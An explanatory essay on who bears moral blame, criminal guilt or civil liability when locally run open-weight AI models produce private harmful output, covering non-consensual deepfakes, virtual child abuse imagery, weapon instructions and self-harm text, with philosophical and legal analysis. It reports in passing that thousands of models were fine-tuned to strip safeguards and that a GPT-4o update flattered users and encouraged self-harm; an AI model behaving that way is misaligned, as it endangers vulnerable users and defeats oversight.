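# Responsibility for harmful outputs of locally run AI models that are never shared

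## Who has a hand in what a local model produces?

A local AI model is a program for generating text or images that runs on hardware its user controls, such as a home computer, so no company sees what the user asks for or what comes out. Most people who run one do so for ordinary reasons like privacy or cost. Some use it to make things that are illegal or that most people would condemn, such as sexual images of real people who never agreed to them, sexual images of children who do not exist, or instructions for making weapons. Public argument about harmful AI output mostly concerns material that people share. When the user shares nothing, it is unclear whether anyone has done wrong. If someone has, it could be the user, the person who altered the model, the website that offered it for download, or the company that trained it.

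### Weights, and what it means to run them

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, which Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Producing the weights is the expensive part. The developer passes huge quantities of text or images through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until its predictions improve. After that the weights stay fixed, and using the model means doing arithmetic with them.

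An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whatever its licence says. People often call such models "open source", but most are released without their training data and pipeline, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

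To run a model at home, the user downloads its weights, loads them into the memory of a graphics card and starts a program that turns a request into numbers, passes them through the weights and converts the result into words or pixels. After the download, none of this needs an internet connection. Memory is the usual obstacle, because the weights have to fit on the card for the model to run at a reasonable speed. Users get round this with quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits but lowers quality somewhat.

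With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the request travels to the provider's servers and the model runs there. The provider sees both the request and the answer, so it can refuse, keep a log, close the account or report the user to the police. It can also watermark images to show that a machine made them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that the provider can withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

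Whether a model is open-weight is separate from whether it runs locally. A company that rents out an open-weight model on its own servers can see as much of what its customers do as any other provider. The power to refuse or log requests belongs to whoever operates the machine.

### From the training run to the user's disk

The developer is the first to influence what a model produces. It selects the training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests, and can weaken particular abilities before release. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI measured how well its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws) and deliberately reduced that ability before release (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

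Other decisions seem purely technical but also affect who can do what with a model. The developer chooses the model's size, which determines whether it fits on a home machine. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes the company's new image model, which comes with compressed builds and a base version meant for further training. Both help hobbyists as well as people with worse purposes. A developer can also stagger a release. Tse and colleagues give the example of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners evaluated in controlled settings before Z.AI offered wider access and finally the weights.

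A developer loses practical control of a model once it publishes it. Tse and colleagues write that the developer can no longer observe or trace what people do with the model. Any safeguards built into the weights remain, though a little further training can often undo them. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has few means of enforcing it. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

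The host stores the model file and makes it available for download. Hugging Face, the central repository for open models, offered more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025. A host can require registration, limit a download to approved people or delete a model's page. It can also promote models. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026), a post on Hugging Face's blog, presented a new model from the Chinese company Alibaba as "on-device" intelligence. Tse and colleagues regard such platforms, together with the businesses that deploy models, as the main means of control left after release. The host's control is limited, however, because it never sees a prompt, deleting a page removes no copy from anyone's computer, and restrictions on the original model do not reliably carry over when someone alters it and uploads the result.

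A modifier changes a model's weights, usually by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small set of new examples that shifts the model towards a new style, language or subject. A skilled person can do this on a single machine. Many modifications are innocent, but Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that a few modifiers can have a large effect, because ordinary users who lack the skill to remove a safeguard can use a version that one capable team has altered and published.

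Modifiers can also remove a model's protections unintentionally. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals, and standard tests may not show it. Removing a protection therefore does not prove intent. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, a modifier becomes a "provider" after significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, whether or not the change was deliberate. A hobbyist's changes seem unlikely to meet that threshold.

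The user is the last person involved and makes the most specific choices. The user picks the version of the model, writes the request, may supply photographs, and decides whether to keep the result. The user can also switch off any external safeguard, such as a filter program that came with the model. Nobody else knows that the output exists. The user controls it only while the file stays on their device, and it can leave through an automatic backup, a repair shop, a theft or a police search.

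One person or company may fill several of these roles. For example, a user who fine-tunes a model on someone's photographs is also a modifier, and in that case the developer and host contributed only general-purpose material.

### What a home computer can run in late 2026

Images are the easier case, because users can generate them at home with little loss of quality. FLUX 3 Image Klein, released in October 2026, has 5.6 billion weights and, according to gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs' open-weights image model FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), needs a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. It makes and edits pictures and can work from up to ten reference images. In Black Forest Labs' evaluations, it rated above both closed models in the comparison, one of them the company's own. Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that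 Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.1, with 7 billion weights, produces a picture in under thirty seconds on hardware like the RTX 3090, an older gaming card.

Language models need more memory. *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop*, in Open Magazine, reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights for consumer hardware, in August 2026. On 4 December Alibaba followed with Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion weights but activates only some 3 billion at a time. After quantisation it runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026) in the Taiwanese daily 自由時報. The strongest open-weight models are much larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion weights, roughly a hundred times as many as Muse Glimmer. Some methods let very large models run on small machines. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept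 gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes one that ran a 1.5-terabyte model with 25 gigabytes of memory, though slowly.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on how the gap is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The 2026 analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private figure probably better reflects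 ability on unfamiliar tasks. Overall, three to ten months is a fair range.

These figures describe the best open-weight models, most of which no ordinary household can run at a useful speed. Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, lag the frontier by six to twelve months. Its data end in August 2025, and it warned that the real gap may be somewhat longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

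### Four cases

Four cases test the arguments about responsibility. In each, the user runs the model at home and never shows the output to anyone.

*Case A* is an intimate deepfake, a realistic sexual or nude image of a real, identifiable adult, made without that person's consent. The person depicted doesn't know the image exists and has suffered no distress or loss of reputation. The user may still have wronged them, but without injuring them, so the wrong would be more like a trespass that leaves no trace than an assault. There is also a risk that the image leaks later, which could cause them distress or harm their reputation.

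*Case B* is a realistic sexual image of a child who does not exist, often called virtual CSAM (child sexual abuse material). Any victim must therefore be someone outside the picture. Real children may have been wronged earlier, if photographs of them or of their abuse were used to train the model. Other children may be in danger later, if such images make the user more likely to abuse a child, though whether they do is disputed. Whoever modified the model matters a great deal here, since Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. In the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, an American court faced the question of whether the state may punish someone merely for keeping such images at home.

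*Case C* is a set of written instructions for a weapon. If the user reads them out of curiosity and closes the file, nobody is harmed. The people at risk are strangers, and only if the user acts on the instructions. Much therefore depends on how much the instructions add to what a library or a search engine already offers. The lag behind closed models also matters most in this case, because a weaker model may give instructions that do not work. But the lag is only limited reassurance. A report of October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, already public but not yet delivered to users, into working exploits.

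*Case D* is text that harms the user who asked for it, for instance by encouraging self-harm or giving dangerous medical advice. Keeping the text private doesn't prevent this harm, and the user's family may suffer a loss as well. GPT-4o's faulty update raised the same danger, but OpenAI could withdraw it. A local copy with the same fault keeps running until its owner stops using it.

### Blame, guilt and liability

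Calling someone "responsible" for one of these outputs can mean three things. Moral blame is a judgement that a person acted badly without an adequate excuse. Anyone can make it, without a court or a statute and arguably without an injured party. Criminal guilt is a court's finding that a person did something the law had already forbidden, usually with some knowledge or intention. The state brings the case, must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and may punish the person. A crime does not always need a victim, because a legislature can criminalise simply creating or possessing something. Civil liability is a duty to compensate an injured person, who must sue and show, on a lower standard of proof, that the defendant is legally answerable for the injury, for example through negligence (a failure to take reasonable care).

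The same facts can establish one of these kinds of responsibility and not the others. In Case A the user may deserve blame from the start, but is guilty of a crime only where a statute covers private making or keeping. Civil liability is also unlikely, partly because the person depicted cannot sue over something they have never heard of. In Case D, by contrast, the user committed no crime by asking for the text and it would be harsh to blame them, yet they or their family might sue the developer, the party furthest from the event. A modifier who accidentally weakened a model's refusals deserves little blame and has probably committed no crime, but might face a negligence claim.

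Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently in different countries, which makes it harder to say who is accountable for a harm. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modification after release as an open question, even though one of the two organisations behind their framework develops open-weight models itself.

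## Can it be wrong to make something nobody else will see?

Discussions of private conduct often start from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people. Mill thought that neither the adult's own good nor other people's opinion that the conduct is foolish or disgusting was reason enough. The principle still allows moral criticism, and Mill thought we may argue with people who behave badly, or avoid them. A user could therefore do something wrong at home that the state should not punish. But if a private output harms nobody, it is hard to say what the user did wrong.

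In *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (four volumes, 1984–1988), the American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg defined harm more precisely than Mill had. On his account, one person harms another by setting back their interests in a way that wrongs them. An interest is something a person has a stake in, such as health, money or a good name. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback, but the rival hasn't harmed the shopkeeper in Feinberg's sense because it has violated no right. A person can also be wronged without being harmed on balance, as when a broken promise happens to leave them better off.

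Feinberg made two further points that matter for files nobody else sees. First, people can be harmed without knowing it. A slander that circulates in a distant town damages its target's reputation even if the target never hears of it. Second, a risk of harm can justify state intervention. The worse the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before the state may step in, and the more valuable the activity, the more risk everyone should tolerate.

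Two of the four cases are fairly easy on this view. In Case D, where a model gives the user text that injures them, the user mainly endangers themselves. Mill would let friends and doctors argue with them but wouldn't let the state punish them for asking. He made exceptions for children and for people who cannot look after themselves, and these may cover someone who asks about suicide in a crisis. Whether the developer wronged the user is a separate question, because a developer's conduct affects other people.

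In Case C, the weapon instructions, any wrong is carelessness with other people's safety. A user who leaves working instructions on a family computer puts strangers at greater risk than one who reads them once and deletes them. Privacy matters only because it lowers that risk.

Case A, the intimate deepfake, is harder. Feinberg's slander victim is worse off because strangers now think less of them, but a hidden image changes nobody's opinion except perhaps the user's. The only harm in Case A is the chance of a leak, unless people have an interest in how others use their likeness even when that use doesn't affect their lives.

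The picture in Case B shows nobody whose interests the user could set back. In *Harmless Wrongdoing*, Feinberg called such cases "free-floating evils", meaning bad states of affairs that give nobody a personal grievance. He accepted that they may exist but thought they rarely, if ever, justify punishment.

### The deepfake nobody can discover

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, takes up a thought experiment by the philosopher Carl Öhman that removes the chance of a leak altogether. A woman puts ordinary pictures of herself online. A man who doesn't have her consent feeds them to a model and makes a pornographic video of her. Öhman stipulates that she can never find out and that nobody else can ever see the video. He thinks most people would still say the man did something wrong, and he draws out a conflict between three claims:

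1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally not wrong.
3. If the deepfake can never be discovered or distributed, nothing of moral importance separates it from the fantasy.

Each claim is plausible, but they can't all be true, a problem Öhman calls the pervert's dilemma. Someone who wants to keep the first two claims has to find the difference that the third denies, and Öhman shows that the obvious candidates fail. Effort can't be the difference, even if more effort suggests more determination. A fantasy that took hours to elaborate would be no worse than a fleeting one, and a deepfake that took one click would be no better than a laborious one. It is also unclear why it should matter that a deepfake physically exists on a disk if nobody can ever come across it.

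Öhman's own solution is to change the level at which we describe the act. In his post *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020), the philosopher John Danaher explains this method with the example of a racial insult. The person who hears the insult may shrug it off and be unharmed, yet it can still demean everyone in the group. Öhman thinks deepfakes work in the same way. A video considered only in terms of its maker and its subject is no worse than a fantasy, but the wider practice involves men making sexual images of women in a society that already treats women as sexual objects, and it reinforces that treatment. Sexual fantasy as such has no comparable role, because nearly everyone fantasises.

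Öhman accepts that a single video, considered alone, is no worse than a fantasy. The practice would be just as bad without any one video, as a heap of sand remains a heap when someone takes away a grain. This view may be a sound judgement on a culture, but it provides little basis for blaming a particular user.

Kirkpatrick objects that the explanation depends too much on who the victim is. If the person in the video were a rich, white, heterosexual Western man, Kirkpatrick expects most people would still say that the video wrongs him, although nobody could plausibly describe it as part of the oppression of rich men. Gender inequality may then explain why most deepfakes are worse than this one, but it can't be what makes them wrong in the first place. Öhman, who thinks that a video of a famous actress is worse than one of a male politician, could reply that the rich man has a weaker complaint.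 But he would still need something other than gender inequality to explain why the man has any complaint at all.

Danaher objects that Öhman's argument resembles a familiar feminist criticism of all pornography, so it should also apply to sexual drawings. Öhman thinks it doesn't, because drawing women one has met isn't a common means of oppression. Danaher replies that a man might make the drawing for the same sexist reasons. He adds that deepfakes belong to a system of oppression largely because people share them and use them to attack women, which the thought experiment rules out. That seems right. A video that nobody else sees cannot humiliate a woman or teach other men to despise her. The user might still support the practice by downloading a model altered to undress women, which adds to its popularity. But that harm would come from the download, and would be just as great if he never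 made an image.

### Privacy, reputation and social identity

Benn (2025) argues in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that Case A is not an invasion of privacy, though many people would call it one. A hidden camera in a bedroom intrudes on something private that really happened. The maker of a deepfake may start from a holiday photograph that the subject published, and the sexual part is invented, so the maker learns nothing about the subject's actual life and only simulates a violation of privacy.

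Kirkpatrick reaches a similar conclusion by going through the four kinds of privacy violation that the American legal scholar William Prosser distinguished in 1960. The maker of an undiscoverable deepfake doesn't intrude on anyone's seclusion, publicise embarrassing facts or present anyone to the public in a false light. Kirkpatrick doubts that the fourth kind, appropriating someone's name or likeness for one's own advantage, fits either, because many people make deepfakes to harass or amuse. That reason is less convincing in Case A, where sexual gratification is a fairly obvious advantage. But if appropriation is the wrong, calling it a privacy violation adds little, and we still need to know why people have a say over their likeness.

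Defamation is even less help, because it requires an audience and damage to a reputation, and a private output has no audience. Benn adds that defamation would misdescribe the complaint even if the image were shared. Benn argues that a deepfake of a real child, for example, doesn't portray the child as depraved or ridiculous, and that anyone who thinks it does is blaming the victim.

Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins make a more promising argument, which Kirkpatrick discusses at length. They argue that people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity, meaning roughly who they are to the people around them, because people have an interest in managing their own relationships. Someone who distributes a realistic video of a woman doing things she never did changes how her colleagues and family see her, against her will. Labelling the video as fake may not help much, because the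 impression realistic footage leaves is hard to dismiss.

Story and Jenkins find purely private use worrying, but say it isn't obvious that someone who makes such a video and guards it for personal use does anything inherently wrong. Tampering is intentional, and a user who hides a file isn't trying to change anyone's view of the person in it. The user may start to treat that person differently, which is a reason against making the video. But a fantasy can have the same effect, so this doesn't justify condemning the video while excusing the fantasy.

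Kirkpatrick thinks this hesitation shows that they have misidentified the wrong, and he supports this with an example. A pornographic actor has published a scene. Someone hires a body double, re-enacts the scene frame by frame and uses AI to put the actor's face on the result. The copy shows only what the actor did and the public could already see, so the actor's social identity is intact. Kirkpatrick thinks the actor is still wronged, and he compares the copy to a forged cheque. Suppose Ann owes Ben £50 and means to pay, but Ben steals her chequebook and forges a cheque to himself for exactly that amount. Ben gets only what he was owed, yet he has wronged Ann because the decision to pay was hers. Kirkpatrick adds that the forgery would wrong her even if Ben died before he could cash the cheque.

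### Consent and authority

Benn and Kirkpatrick both conclude that the user in Case A wrongs the person depicted, though for different reasons.

Benn starts with ordinary photographs and argues that making a sexual image of someone needs its own consent. Agreeing to have sex is not agreeing to be recorded, so a hidden camera in a holiday flat wrongs a couple who were doing nothing improper. Benn identifies two connections that tie a person to an image closely enough for their consent to matter. One is identifiability, since the image looks like them. The other is material, because a photograph records light that came from that person, and it remains a photograph of them even when it is too blurred for anyone to recognise. Both connections can survive editing. People have retouched photographs since the Victorian period, and a phone filter may alter a picture before the camera stores it, so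 Benn sees no sharp line beyond which a doctored photograph stops being an image of its subject.

Benn uses an idea from the philosopher Michael Rea to explain how a harmless holiday picture can come to need sexual consent. Rea noticed that the same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe was pornography in *Hustler* but not in *Life*. On his view, whether an image is pornography depends on how its intended audience can reasonably be expected to use it. Adding sexual content to someone's picture changes that use, so the new picture requires consent that the original didn't. Benn also rejects the idea that people give this consent when they accept a website's terms, because hardly anyone reads the terms and sexual consent has stricter rules than other kinds. For example, a relative may agree to surgery on behalf of an unconscious patient, but nobody may agree to sex or pornography on the patient's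 behalf.

This view fits local image models well when the user supplies reference photographs, but less neatly when the user types only a famous name. Benn discusses Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail isn't a picture of Churchill, because nothing connects the ant to him. A model that can draw a named actress has almost certainly learned from pictures of her, so there is a connection, but the model also learned from millions of other images. Benn leaves open whether the user's intention to depict her would be enough without any photograph, though the argument seems to suggest it would be.

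Everyone agrees that the hidden camera wrongs the couple, but a sceptic could say that this is because it spies on something that really happened. If spying is what makes consent necessary, the requirement doesn't carry over to an invented scene. Benn answers that privacy comes down to consent, since we happily give up privacy to people we choose to let in. This shows that consent matters for access to something private, but doesn't quite show that it matters when nothing private is involved.

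Kirkpatrick tries to supply the missing reason with bare wrongs, acts that wrong someone without harming them. Someone who secretly breaks a promise not to photograph a friend wrongs the friend, even if nobody ever discovers the photograph. A trespasser who leaves no trace still wrongs the homeowner. Following the philosopher David Owens, Kirkpatrick explains these cases by distinguishing two kinds of interest. Some interests, such as being liked or staying healthy, exist whether or not anyone has duties towards us. Others are interests in having the authority to decide what people may do to us. He argues that we care about this authority for its own sake, so someone can violate it without making our lives worse.

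He then claims that people have this kind of authority over their face, voice and other identifying features. A deepfake uses those features to create a performance the person never gave. Permission to look at a published photograph doesn't include permission to use it to depict the person doing something new. A watermark doesn't make the deepfake acceptable, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't make the forgery acceptable. Keeping the file secret doesn't make it acceptable either.

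An obvious objection is that this forbids too much, since people show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, paint celebrities and draw rude cartoons of politicians, all without asking. Kirkpatrick replies that these people depict their subjects. A painter interprets a face through skill and perception, and nobody takes the painting for an act by the sitter. The maker of a deepfake simulates the subject by running their biometric data through a program that produces a new performance. He uses the same distinction to answer Öhman's dilemma. A fantasy stays in the mind, where other people have no authority over it, even if a yearbook picture prompted it, whereas a deepfake is an object in the world built out of another person's features.

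Kirkpatrick's distinction between depicting and simulating is the weakest part of the argument. A gifted artist might paint a sexual picture of his neighbour so realistic that it looks like a photograph, while another man gets an almost identical picture from a local model in thirty seconds. If only the source of the image matters, the model's user wrongs the neighbour in a way that the artist doesn't, yet many people would think the two men had treated her equally badly. Benn's view handles this case better, because both men used her likeness to make pornography. Kirkpatrick's distinction also gives weight to the artist's labour, although Öhman had already given good reasons to doubt that effort matters.

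Kirkpatrick and Feinberg may also disagree less than they seem to. If authority over one's likeness is a real interest, then the user in Case A sets it back and violates a right in doing so, which is all that Feinberg's definition of harm requires. Kirkpatrick avoids the word because he reserves "harm" for damage to a person's welfare. The choice of definition matters in law, since a legislator who accepts the harm principle will want to know whether the user's act counts as harm. It changes little in morality, because whether the act wrongs the person depicted depends on whether they have this authority.

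Kirkpatrick compares private deepfakes with the rape of an unconscious person who never finds out, which nearly everyone recognises as a grave wrong, but he admits that intuitions about deepfakes are less firm. Some readers will see a private deepfake as only an extension of fantasy. He calls this an intuition stalemate and aims only to explain the wrong to people who already believe private deepfakes are wrong, so his account cannot be evidence against someone who doesn't.

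Räsänen raises another challenge in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* (2026), arguing that people who accept online sex work cannot consistently judge pornographic deepfakes worse than other deepfakes. If selling sexual images is a job like any other, faking a sexual image should be no worse than faking an image of someone giving a speech. Räsänen only wants to expose the inconsistency, not to defend deepfakes or attack sex work. Benn's remark about unconscious patients suggests a reply. Even people with relaxed views about pornography let relatives consent to surgery on a patient's behalf but not to sex. They evidently believe that sexual decisions belong to the individual in an especially strict way, and someone can believe that while approving of those who choose to sell sexual images. This is a stronger claim than that consent matters, however, and people who condemn pornographic deepfakes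 more than other deepfakes need to defend it.

### How people judge private making

Öhman offered no data for his claim that most people would condemn the undiscoverable video. The nearest evidence is *Violation of my body* (2024), a survey of 315 people in the United States about imaginary deepfakes of themselves, made without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed making such deepfakes, opposed sharing them even more, and objected most when the content was sexual. Some were more tolerant of people who only seek the material out. Opinions also varied with the maker's relationship to the respondent. In earlier research by Dean Fido and colleagues, participants also thought a deepfake less harmful when its maker kept it for sexual gratification than when he shared it.

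People distinguish between making and sharing, but most of those surveyed still object to making. That partly supports Öhman's first claim, but it can't support the version he needs, because nobody can react to a deepfake of themselves without knowing about it. A respondent who imagines the image also imagines finding out about it, and perhaps imagines it leaking, so the disapproval may come from the risks that the thought experiment excludes. To test whether people object to the making itself, researchers would have to ask about somebody other than the respondent, and describe a file that its maker deleted before anyone else saw it or one that no one could recover.

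Reactions to real cases are more mixed. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, studied how Reddit users responded to posts about such images. When one man confessed with remorse that he had made images of a woman he liked, but had neither kept nor shared them, many commenters comforted him and praised his regret. When another described making images of his female friends as exciting and addictive, many asked which tool he used, and some gave instructions. Most commenters advised a woman who discovered that her partner had made sexual images of her to leave him, but a few said he had done nothing inherently wrong because the two were already intimate. The study covers only three threads, with 37, 91 and 23 replies from people who chose to respond, so it can't establish how common each attitude is. It does show that the stalemate Kirkpatrick describes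 also occurs outside academic philosophy.

### When the child in the picture does not exist

Benn's and Kirkpatrick's arguments both depend on there being a real person whose permission was required. Benn's argument applies fully to a sexual deepfake of a real child, because a child cannot consent and so the image always wrongs them. In Case B there is no such child, so anyone who thinks the user does wrong needs a different argument.

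Making an image that nobody else sees might still wrong the people whose photographs trained the model. Benn notes that image generators learn from photographs of real people. If the connection between those people and the generated images never breaks, everyone whose picture was used in training could object when someone uses the model to make pornography. That would give a complaint to millions of people whose contribution to any one image is undetectable, and Benn allows that the connection can become too thin to matter, as it would if a single pixel of someone's photograph supplied a skin colour. The complaint is much stronger when a modifier has fine-tuned a model on photographs of particular children, and strongest when the photographs record their abuse. In that case there are real victims, and the user benefits from what others did to them, often without knowing who they are. Two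 users could therefore make indistinguishable images at home, and a real child could have a complaint about only one of them because of how someone else trained the model.

Another answer concerns the user's character, and it makes Case B less puzzling than Case A. Öhman's dilemma arises because ordinary sexual fantasies about adults seem innocent. Danaher observes that people are less tolerant of someone who regularly fantasises about sex with a child, since the fantasy may express a desire that is itself objectionable. If the fantasy is already open to criticism, it isn't puzzling that the image is too. Making the image may also be worse than having the fantasy, because the user acts on the desire, gives it a lasting form and perhaps strengthens it.

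But criticism of a desire has limits. People don't choose whom they are attracted to, so they can only be blamed for what they do with the attraction, such as feeding it. The same criticism would apply to a story or a drawing, so it gives no special reason to worry about AI. It also doesn't establish that there is a victim. Danaher himself says that even if such fantasies are wrong, the law shouldn't necessarily police them, and it may be better for the person to reflect on them and try to change.

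The reaction to Case B goes beyond harm, as a related puzzle shows. The philosopher Morgan Luck pointed out that most people accept murder in a video game but not the sexual abuse of a child in one, although neither act injures anybody. A strict follower of Feinberg would have to treat the two alike unless one makes real offences more likely. Most people who condemn only the virtual abuse seem to be judging what it means to enjoy it. Players usually enjoy virtual murder as a contest, whereas a sexual image is meant to arouse the viewer with what it depicts.

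The philosopher Neil Levy, as summarised by Benn, argues that virtual child pornography makes inequality sexually attractive and so harms women as a group. Critics object that this argument identifies the wrong victims, because it isn't directly about children. Like Öhman's argument, it is also weak when nobody else sees the image, since a file on one man's computer can affect women's standing only through his own attitudes and behaviour.

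The remaining concern is danger to real children. Some researchers argue that such images encourage people to commit abuse, though Benn warns that causal links between pornography and harm have been very hard to establish. If the link is real, Case B becomes like Case C, where the user puts strangers at risk. An adult may also use the images to persuade a child that abuse is normal. Benn treats this as wrong in itself, whatever the abuser uses, and the image is then no longer private, since the abuser has shown it to someone. The argument against the user in Case B depends on what the desire reveals, what the model was trained on and what the image might lead to. Because it doesn't depend on any wrong to the child in the picture, it differs from the argument against the maker of an intimate deepfake and is in some ways less secure.

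### Do private files stay private?

Danaher's main reply to Öhman is that a file, unlike a fantasy, can be copied, sent and used as a weapon. He knows of no deepfake that is guaranteed to stay private, and he suspects he would mind such images less if they were. If he is right, this risk is a moral difference between deepfakes and fantasies, so the third claim is false and the dilemma is easy to solve for every deepfake made so far.

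The size of that risk is uncertain, but Le and Döring collected useful evidence on how people find such files. They analysed 134 Reddit posts from between 2017 and early 2025 that described particular cases of deepfake pornography. Bystanders, who had come across the material without making it or appearing in it, wrote 61 of the posts (45.5%), victims wrote 43 (32.1%) and perpetrators wrote 30 (22.4%). In 54 posts, the perpetrator was the bystander's current or former partner. In half of the posts, the victim was a current or former friend or acquaintance of the perpetrator, and in just over a quarter the two were strangers. Where the posts mentioned gender, the victims were overwhelmingly women and the perpetrators overwhelmingly men.

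People made these discoveries in ordinary ways. An 18-year-old looked through her boyfriend's recently deleted photos and found dozens of pictures of a mutual friend, including AI-generated nudes. A woman using a laptop she shared with her partner found emails about pornography subscriptions and AI-generated images of women they knew. A man opened a folder on his brother's computer and worried that images of his own partner might be in it. Another woman noticed repeated visits on her partner's computer to "nudify" websites, which generate naked pictures from clothed ones.

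Local models would have prevented some of this. A user who generates images locally leaves no record of visits to a nudify site and no subscription emails. The folder and the deleted photos would still be there, and so would the model, whose name may reveal its purpose. People who share a home or a computer with the user are best placed to find them, and they often know the person in the images.

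These figures don't give the probability that someone will discover a private file. Bystanders post only after somebody has found something, so files that stay hidden mostly produce no posts. Some of the 134 cases also involved deliberate distribution or threats. Le and Döring didn't screen systematically for invented stories, and they warn that their search probably favoured popular and dramatic posts. The study does show that people find private files in ordinary ways, without hacking or any decision by the user to publish.

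It also shows that the first person to suffer may be someone other than the person depicted. The bystanders described disgust, anger and loss of self-worth, and some had to decide whether to tell the women in the pictures. Telling them would cause the distress that secrecy had spared them, but keeping quiet would help hide what someone had done to a friend.

Users can also later decide to share what they meant to keep private. One woman interviewed for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) had made kissing and hugging videos with her boyfriend, by mutual agreement, using an AI app called Luma. The videos stayed private during the relationship, but after they separated and she married, he sent them to her husband in revenge. The same could happen with an intimate deepfake whose maker sincerely meant to keep it to himself.

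Under Feinberg's approach to risk, this is enough to make Case A a familiar kind of wrong. A leaked intimate image can do severe and lasting damage, and the user's pleasure doesn't justify exposing someone else to that risk. The person exposed also doesn't know about the risk and can't reduce it. The argument doesn't depend on people having special rights over their likeness, so it should persuade people on both sides of Kirkpatrick's stalemate.

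This argument has less force against a careful user. The remorseful man on Reddit said he had kept and shared nothing. If that was true, he had put the woman at very little risk, and on Danaher's view he had done little worse than fantasise about her. Benn and Kirkpatrick would both say that he wronged her by making the images, and that deleting them did not undo the wrong.

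## Why does criminal law punish mere possession, and does the reasoning reach AI images?

Even if a user wrongs someone by making a private deepfake, it doesn't follow that the state should punish him. If the state does want to punish him, it will often be easier to charge him with having the file than with making it, because police who search a computer find files but may find little evidence of who created them. Possession offences make it a crime to have something, whether or not the person uses or shares it. They are the criminal laws most likely to apply to someone who runs a model at home, and they are among the hardest to justify.

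Possession offences are also very common. In *Policing Possession*, Dubber (2001) counted 153 of them in New York law, covering guns, drugs, gambling records and devices that speed up a taxi's meter. In 1998, police in the state made 106,565 arrests for these offences, 17.9% of all arrests. Only 295 of the cases reached a verdict, while 33,219 of the people arrested went to prison or jail. Dubber's explanation is that possession is so easy to prove that almost every defendant pleads guilty.

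The law makes possession easy to prove. A person can possess something they have never touched if they have control over it. In New York, being in the same car or room as illegal drugs can create a presumption of knowing possession, which the defendant has to rebut. Some drug offences don't require the person to know what they had. Rules like these could catch the wrong people when the contraband is a computer file. A woman who discovers her partner's generated images on a laptop they share also has control of the files, and the longer she hesitates about what to do, the more she looks like a possessor. The federal statute that prosecutors used against Steven Anderegg requires knowing possession, which protects someone who never opened the folder but perhaps not someone who did.

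Dubber's deeper objection is that the law transfers danger from a thing to its owner. In medieval law, a householder had to pay for damage that his axe or his dog had caused, unless he gave it up at once. Modern law treats a person who has a gun as dangerous because the gun is dangerous, and the state can lock him up without showing that he harmed anyone. Dubber thinks possession laws have replaced the old vagrancy laws, which police used to clear away people they considered undesirable.

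### Punishing people for what might happen

The usual defence of possession offences is that the object may lead to harm later. Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch examine this defence in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011; reviewed at length in Ferzan's 2013 *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*), beginning with what they call the Standard Harms Analysis. Under this analysis, a legislator weighs the gravity and likelihood of the eventual harm against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty, and checks that the ban wouldn't infringe rights such as privacy or free expression. Feinberg's approach to risk is much the same.

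Simester and von Hirsch think the case for punishing possession doesn't explain why possession is wrong. A conviction publicly condemns a person, so the state should convict only people who have acted wrongly, and it is hard to see what is wrong with conduct that leads to harm only if somebody later makes a bad decision. A gun in a drawer injures nobody until a person fires it. Banning it because the owner might fire it treats him like a child who can't resist temptation, and banning it because a thief might fire it makes the owner answer for someone else's crime.

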